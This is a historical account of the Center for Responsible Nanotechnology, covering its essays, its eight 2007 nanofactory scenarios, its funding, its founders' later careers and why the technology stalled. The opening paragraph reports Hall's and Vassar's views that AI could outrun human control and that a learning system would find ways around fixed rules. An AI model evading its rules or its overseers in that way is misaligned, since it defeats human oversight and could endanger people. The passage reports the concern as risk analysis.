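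Several essays discussed artificial intelligence (AI). Vassar called it the "most critical danger", because nanofactories could produce so much cheap computing power that people would find AI easier to build than to control, which could lead to human extinction. He wanted the company to sell computers powerful enough to dominate the market, but far less powerful than it could make. J. Storrs Hall thought the danger might arise before nanofactories existed. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, Hall (2006) estimated that a million dollars already bought enough processing power for a human-level machine, if programmers could find efficient methods. He expected such AI to appear first in corporate management, where its makers would design it to compete and worry about ethics later. He also thought a learning system would find ways around fixed rules, so he wanted AI to develop under the supervision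 of institutions that answer to the public, just as children learn to behave morally partly because adults catch them when they don't. If AI did arrive before nanofactories, controlling nanofactories would do little to prevent the first crisis.

The later stages of the plan were meant to address these disagreements by comparing Freitas's twenty years with Vassar's two and working out which policies made sense under either. The task force did not publish such a comparison, and CRN's next large project approached the problem through fiction.

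### Eight scenarios

Jamais Cascio, the futurist who had interviewed Treder and Phoenix in 2006, led the scenario work and became CRN's director of impacts analysis. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank where he and Treder were both fellows, reported on the first workshop in January 2007. According to IEET's *Treder's CRN Develops Nanotech Development Scenarios* (2007), a dozen experts from four countries took part, aiming to write plausible stories about life around 2020 in a world with molecular manufacturing. In September, CRN and World Care held a conference in Tucson on the future of nanotechnology and biotechnology.

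CRN released eight scenarios that December. *Nanotechnology Tomorrows*, the introduction to them, describes several months of "virtual workshops" held by conference call, internet chat and shared documents. CRN had assembled more than 50 potential collaborators from six continents, and the introduction names 30 of them. Nine of the 30 had written task force essays, but none of the four charter members is on the list. The participants' one guideline was that nanofactories should arrive no later than 2022. CRN admitted that fifteen years was "arguably optimistic", though "by no means outrageous".

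Nanowerk, a nanotechnology news site, published the full set. One story begins with a secret American military programme under a president elected in 2008, another with hobbyists building cheap machines that print most of their own parts. Others involve a dispute between Singapore and Malaysia over drinking water, and global warming much worse than the models predicted. One is written as a presidential commission's report and another as a journalist's notebook.

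The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *A Goal Postponed* is the least dramatic of the eight scenarios. In it, early successes delay molecular manufacturing. It starts from real research in 2007, when the Texas company Zyvex was working towards atomically precise silicon, other laboratories were folding DNA into chosen shapes, and a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration hoped to build diamond atom by atom. In the story, Zyvex places every atom of a flat structure correctly in 2011, and by 2017 DNA structures are large enough to see with the naked eye. This work leads to useful sensors and electronics.

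Each success draws interest and money away from machines that can build more machines. Officials at the National Nanotechnology Initiative quietly redefine "molecular nanotechnology", and later "molecular manufacturing", to mean the static structures that laboratories can already make. By 2015 most scientists accept that molecular machines will one day build molecules, but they find the goal uninteresting because a $10,000 machine can already make a structure of a billion atoms in a week. The Nanofactory Collaboration's delays put off funders, and the lack of funds causes more delays. It makes its first small piece of diamond only in 2018.

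In 2022 the Collaboration announces a complete blueprint for a nanofactory, which would make goods at $100 a kilogram instead of $1,000 a milligram. It still needs a few more years of private funding. Some observers revive the old fears of economic or geopolitical collapse, but most people have heard such claims before and won't believe them until they see proof. The story therefore ends without a nanofactory, which breaks the scenario project's only guideline. It is still recognisable as a CRN warning because the technology is close and nobody is preparing for it.

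CRN called the scenarios a springboard for discussion and said that they were neither predictions nor outcomes it wanted. In the introduction, CRN described molecular manufacturing as a "critical uncertainty", the scenario planner's term for something that would have large effects but whose course nobody can foresee. A policy that works well in one future may be dangerous in another, so CRN advised governments and organisations to look for responses that would work in several.

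CRN's own policy of a single international development programme shows how such a test might work. In the story of the secret military programme, the country with the lead has little reason to join an international one. Hobbyists who improve their machines in public would be hard to bring under one authority, and in *A Goal Postponed* no government would pay for a programme it thought unnecessary. CRN left comparisons of this kind to its readers. Almost every story had to include a nanofactory by 2022, so readers could not use the set to judge whether a policy would be worthwhile if the technology came decades later or never.

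### Who took notice

The essays and scenarios were easy to find, but much of the coverage consisted of CRN's own words. The science news site Phys.org ran the March 2006 announcement of the essays and credited CRN as the source. ScienceBlog's *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution* reproduced CRN's release in December 2007. Neither added an outside scientist's opinion. Kurzweil's website reprinted essays and hosted discussion of them. Rawstern published sympathetic interviews with CRN in his nanotechnology newsletter, then joined the scenario group.

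Other attention also came from people who already knew the subject. Christine listed the second set on the Foresight Institute's site in *Eleven new nanotech essays from CRN* and remarked that the authors included "some longtime Foresight participants" as well as new names. Treder and Phoenix did get a chapter on exponential manufacturing into an academic book, *Nanoethics*, though two of its editors, Fritz Allhoff and Patrick Lin, had written a task force essay. The chapter later received a modest citation from outside CRN's circle, when a student science journal at Dartmouth College drew on it for *Molecular Manufacturing*, an article on the technology's social and ethical questions.

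Treder called the scenarios "only a beginning" and hoped they would lead to a thorough investigation of benefits and risks. CRN planned to print them in *Nanotechnology Perceptions* from early 2008. There is no sign that a government or international body used either the essays or the scenarios in making policy. Foresight and Battelle had published the first version of their technical roadmap a week before the scenarios came out, somewhat later than Treder had expected. The task force had still not published its recommendations.

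## Funding, Treder's departure and the end of CRN's work, 2008 onward

CRN had no paid staff when it took on the task force and the scenarios. As of 2006, Treder and Phoenix were working without pay. In November 2007 its home page, *Nanotechnology Research*, described CRN as "completely dependent on small grants and individual contributions". It had donor tiers of $100 a month, or $1,200 a year, and $5,000 a year. A late version of its donor page lists one monthly donor.

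The total CRN raised is unknown. Gifts went through World Care, and the charity's tax figures in ProPublica's *We Care Tucson* start in 2011, after CRN's busiest years. ProPublica also holds returns for most of the earlier years, but only as documents without extracted figures, which may still include a sum for CRN. The 2010 figures in Civic Intelligence's *We Care Tucson* are not encouraging. World Care spent $5.36 million that year, including $5.27 million on four programmes (medical aid, disaster relief, school supplies and recycling). According to the return, the charity's total annual contributions from 2006 to 2010 ranged from $3.6 million to $4.6 million, and more than nine-tenths of the 2010 total was donated goods. Even in a good year, donations to CRN would barely change these totals.

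### The five-year assessment

In February 2008 Treder gave a mostly cheerful review of CRN's first five years. Calls for a moratorium had found little support. He believed that most people now agreed with CRN that the technology should be developed as fast as was safe and responsible, and that the public understood how serious the risks were and now ranked them above the toxicity of small particles.

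The moratorium campaign did fail, but governments were already spending heavily on nanoscale technologies and had their own reasons to ignore it. Treder gave no evidence for his claim about the public, which is hard to believe given how little coverage CRN's essays and scenarios received. He was more careful about policy, acknowledging that CRN might be wrong to favour top-down control.

He saw that everything else depended on urgency. If nanofactories were a long way off, he wrote, people could treat CRN's other positions as academic. He then gave CRN's original forecast beside a new one that put the dates back by about five years:

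| Molecular manufacturing | Original forecast | Forecast in early 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| "might become a reality" | by 2010 | by 2010 to 2015 |
| "likely" (in 2008, "more plausibly") | by 2015 | by 2015 to 2020 |
| "almost certainly" | by 2020 | by 2020 to 2025 |

All of these dates have passed, and as of December 2026 nobody has demonstrated a nanofactory or a general-purpose fabricator that could build one. A claim that something "might" happen by 2010 is hard to get wrong, but CRN twice said "almost certainly" and was wrong both times.

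The revision should perhaps have worried Treder more than it did. CRN's latest expected arrival date was seventeen years away in early 2003, and the later end of its new range was still seventeen years away in early 2008, after five years of what Treder called "remarkable progress."

Treder took comfort from what he saw as a shift in mainstream scientists' forecasts. He wrote that they had moved from "never" to the end of the century, then to 2050 at the earliest, and most recently to "perhaps around 2030 or so". He concluded that the two camps were converging, though even 2030 now looks too early. He named no scientist who had changed position, and two years earlier the National Research Council's committee had declined to predict how well such systems would work or how anyone would achieve them.

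The delay gave the world the time that CRN had asked for. In 2005 Treder had estimated that preparing for molecular manufacturing could take twenty years, and by 2025 neither the technology nor the institutions to manage it existed.

### Treder leaves for IEET

Treder ended his assessment by saying CRN needed to step back and decide what it most wanted to achieve in the next five years. He left within about a year. Hughes's IEET notice of 16 December 2011 says Treder was managing director there for three years. A short profile, Aging Analytics' *Mike Treder*, says he was CRN's executive director for six years, starting in 2002. Both suggest he left CRN at the end of 2008, though neither gives a month.

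Hughes had been running IEET, but a promotion at Trinity College left him with less time for it, so he persuaded Treder to take over full-time. Treder recruited dozens of writers and edited their work. At the end of 2011 he handed the job to Hank Pellissier, one of his recruits, and became an IEET fellow. This explains why IEET wanted Treder, but not why he was willing to leave the organisation he had co-founded. Six years of unpaid work is an obvious possible reason, but Hughes mentions neither a salary nor any dissatisfaction with CRN.

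It is also unclear who ran CRN after that. Phoenix, the remaining founder, still had the title of director of research in 2014.

### The blog and the website

CRN's blog was still active in the last days of 2008, with contributions from guest writers. On 22 December it published a post by Tihamer Toth-Fejel on progress in mechanosynthesis, building molecules by placing atoms or small groups of atoms exactly where a designer wants them. Another blogger summarised the post the next day on a page that opens with *Graphene memory device at Rice University* (2008).

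Toth-Fejel reported that Philip Moriarty, a scientist working in the UK, had won funding to test in the laboratory a set of tool tips and reactions for building diamond-like structures atom by atom, which Freitas and his colleague Ralph Merkle had worked out in theory. The team on a Zyvex-led project with US military research money expected to be placing about ten million atoms an hour in perfect silicon structures in four years. For comparison, two IBM researchers needed 22 hours in 1989 to spell out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms, as the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* recalls.

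Ten million atoms an hour would have been an enormous advance, but still far too slow for making things. A gram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²² atoms, so placing them at that rate would take some 245 billion years. Toth-Fejel hoped that probes would soon build more probes, and that the resulting growth would make the steady improvement of computer chips "look like it's standing still". CRN had long made the same argument about exponential manufacturing, but there was still no tool that could make a copy of itself.

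The nanotechnology blogs around CRN were also becoming less active. IEEE Spectrum's *The Shrinking Nanotechnology Blog Universe* reports that Howard Lovy, who had introduced CRN's blog to his readers in 2005, had signed off, and that Richard Jones was likely to post less often on Soft Machines. The columnist wondered whether this meant something for the whole field or whether each blogger had private reasons. Lovy wrote in his farewell that he was proud to have spoken for people who thought government and business had taken nanotechnology in the wrong direction, which the columnist took to mean away from Drexler's ideas and towards materials science.

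CRN seems to have ended without a closing announcement, as none has been found. Its website footer described the organisation in the present tense in November 2007 and in the past tense in a later version. The dates of the last blog post and newsletter are uncertain, so it is not known when CRN's work ended, and the cause is also unknown.

### Phoenix's second thoughts, 2014

Phoenix remained interested in molecular manufacturing. In August 2014 he spoke to Nick Beckstead of the Future of Humanity Institute for the Open Philanthropy Project, which was investigating the technology as a possible cause of global catastrophe. GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) summarises what he said and lists CRN among groups worth learning about.

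His view of the dangers had changed little. A factory that copied itself in a day could become about a billion in a month, after thirty doublings. He thought someone would probably try to make grey goo eventually, but that other dangers would come well before it. Each grey goo machine would need a mobile nanofactory, a computer, and a way to gather and process raw material, all of them tiny.

War still worried Phoenix most. Nuclear rivals can deter each other because each knows roughly what the other could do in return. With nanofactories, weapons and defences would change too fast for rivals to judge this, and Phoenix thought attack would be much easier than defence. A country that expected a rival to get the technology might bomb the rival's industry first, or subject it to very intrusive surveillance. He still had some hope, because people had left many dangerous uses of biotechnology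 alone.

Phoenix had changed his mind about how the technology should arrive. He described two routes. In one, a government develops it in secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. The project works on several components at once and designs products before it can make them. Phoenix thought this might take as little as ten years, possibly without any warning. The project could manage with less famous physicists and chemists, so outsiders might not see leading ones stop publishing.

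In the other, hobbyists and academics work in the open, a piece at a time. Phoenix's model was RepRap, a project Adrian Bowyer started in 2005 to make a 3D printer that could print its own plastic parts. Phoenix thought that, with a well-planned start, such a community had a reasonable chance of building objects about a thousandth of a millimetre across, with molecular precision, within five years. It would probably begin with self-assembling DNA and then add molecular motors. Even at billions of molecules a second, making anything large would take a long time. Hobbyists would also need cheaper instruments, because an ordinary light microscope cannot show most of what they would be making.

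Phoenix now preferred the open route because it had no military component, would be gradual, and was less likely to give one country a decisive lead. GiveWell notes that this reversed his earlier position. In 2003 he and Treder had wanted a single development programme and permanently locked nanofactories, which is nearly the opposite of a loose public community. Phoenix answered that hobbyists would lack the money and coordination to build a nanofactory soon, so society could adjust along the way. That is reasonable for the early stages, but it doesn't address what happens when the hobbyists, or someone who has read their published work, get close to building one.

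He was also unsure about the open route. He suggested that a donor first pay a group of experts to check his analysis and decide whether the technology was too dangerous to develop even that way. If they approved, the donor could hire a few scientists, fund them and their students to design cheap kits for hobby groups, and support research on the chemistry and the motors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, lists the interview as *Chris Phoenix, Co-Founder and Director of Research, Center for Responsible Nanotechnology* (2014). The listing gives the topics but does not evaluate these proposals.

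### Why the nanofactory did not arrive

One likely reason is that hardly anyone funded the research. In 2014 Phoenix put spending on molecular manufacturing at about $1 million a year, excluding any secret projects. He also said that scientists who worked on it had risked their careers since the mid-1990s. Many of their colleagues thought it impossible. Leaders of the National Nanotechnology Initiative and of an industry group, the NanoBusiness Alliance, also opposed it, because they feared that talk of its dangers would make politicians cut nanotechnology funding in general.

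CRN wanted governments to fund research on molecular manufacturing. If he was right about those leaders, the warnings CRN used to get governments' attention also gave the rest of the field a reason to keep its distance. The hostility was older than CRN, but six years of warnings about arms races are unlikely to have helped.

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* blames the idea itself. Its author studied nanotechnology in India in the early 2010s, began on Drexler's side and reluctantly came round to Smalley's. The essay calls Drexler's picture of tiny machines "dry" and the chemistry that succeeded "wet". Its best example is the quantum dot, a crystal a few nanometres wide whose colour depends on its size. A small particle of cadmium selenide glows blue and a larger one red. Chemists control the colour through how the crystals grow, without a mechanical arm to place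 the atoms. Quantum dots are now in television screens, and their discovery and synthesis won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Nanoparticles made of fatty molecules carry the active ingredient in mRNA vaccines. The essay argues that nanotechnology did succeed, but in products that are rarely called nanotechnology.

The essay explains very well where the money and talent went. CRN's 2007 scenario *A Goal Postponed* had imagined something similar, with useful static structures drawing interest away from machines that build machines, though it still expected a complete nanofactory blueprint by 2022. The essay is weaker as an argument that Drexler's machines cannot work. Drexler proposed using a tip in a vacuum to bond one molecule to a fixed surface, and the colour of a quantum dot has little bearing on whether that is possible.

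The essay also compares nanotechnology with AI, and argues that AI would find it harder to survive the failure of its public image. Nanotechnology researchers could drop the assembler and carry on, because their products never depended on it. The US programme's funding had also been patient, totalling a little over $45 billion since 2001 by the highest estimate. AI has had the promise of a humanlike mind in its name since the 1950s, the chatbot is both the demonstration and the product, and its funding is far larger and mostly private. If the public stopped believing in that promise, the author expects a violent fall in what investors think AI is worth. The comparison is more about image and money than technical progress, since the author grants that AI already does useful work, including proving theorems, whereas no assembler has ever done any.

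The shortage of money and the essay's explanation probably both played a part. By the essay's figure, the US programme has averaged about $1.8 billion a year, well over a thousand times what Phoenix thought the world was spending on molecular manufacturing. With so little money behind it, slow progress is weak evidence about whether the machines are possible. But funders also had reason to stay away, because wet chemistry kept producing things people could sell, while the dry approach needed years of work before it could produce anything.
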